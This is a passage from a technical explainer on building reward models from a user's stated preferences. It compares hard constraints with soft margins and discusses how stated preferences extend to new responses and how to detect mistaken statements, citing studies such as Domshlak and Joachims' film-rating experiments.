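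A single score also can't always represent strict priority between objectives. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which decisions require a list of utilities in order of priority instead of one number. With one number, a large enough gain on the second objective can outweigh a small risk to the first. However, a single score with finite margins can satisfy any finite set of comparisons between known responses, as long as the comparisons contain no cycle.

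Even these constraints are harder to guarantee with a neural network, because training may stop before finding a solution even when one exists. One remedy is to freeze every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of features, and refit only that layer. Every local optimum of the constrained problem is then a global optimum, and a solver can find the best fit or establish that no weights for that layer satisfy the constraints.

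### New responses and mistaken statements

Making a reward model satisfy every constraint may barely change its scores outside the pairs the user compared. Suppose the user chose the shorter answer to each of three questions, but raters usually prefer longer answers. A model flexible enough to adjust individual scores can rank those three short answers first and still score the longer answer to a fourth question higher.

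Shared features extend the user's preferences to only some new responses. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes each comparison as a cut through the space of possible weights, which leaves a smaller cone. If the weights can take any value, the user's statements determine the ranking of a new pair only if its δ is a sum of non-negative multiples of the stated δs. With four statements and 768 features, this is true of almost no new pair. Having many features therefore makes the constraints easy to satisfy but leaves the ranking of nearly all new pairs to the raters.

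General statements of preference can help. Domshlak and Joachims tested their method on film ratings from 45 people. They used software to turn the ratings into general statements, such as a preference for 1980s thrillers over certain horror films. The fitted scores ordered about 27% of pairs incorrectly, compared with 50% for guessing. Statements about individual films led to more errors. A user who says "I prefer brief answers" also gives the developer more information than one who picks a single brief answer, but the developer must decide which pairs of responses the statement covers.

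A constraint also enforces the user's mistakes, however many raters disagree. The LoRe user's three brevity choices alone would put all the weight on brevity. Adding the choice of references as one more comparison in the loss lowers that weight to 0.58, but imposing it as a constraint forces the weight below one half. If that choice was a mistake, it has outweighed three correct ones and changed the ranking of many new responses. Some elicitation methods, such as the one in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), assume that every answer is correct, though that paper also describes an earlier method that allows a limited number of wrong answers.

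Domshlak and Joachims suggest a soft margin for inconsistent statements, which allows violations but penalises them. In their film experiments, it reduced the error rate. The statements in those experiments came from software that summarised the ratings imperfectly, so the result does not show that people's own statements are equally unreliable. A soft margin also removes the guarantee that the reward respects the user's stated preferences, since a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for reversing one.

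Asking the user is safer. When no function fits all the statements, Greco and colleagues find the smallest sets of statements whose removal would restore a solution, and let the person choose which set to remove. They also point out that the statements may be correct and the model too simple or missing a criterion that matters. For the user who likes medium-length answers, removing either statement would make the constraints satisfiable, but the right repair is to add a feature.

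To find mistakes that conflict with nothing else the user said, the developer can refit the model without each constraint in turn and see how much the raters' loss falls. A large fall means that the statement goes strongly against the raters' data, so it is worth asking the user to confirm it. Until then, the developer could impose considered instructions as constraints and treat quick clicks as ordinary comparisons, but the reward model might then violate a preference that the user has expressed only by clicking.
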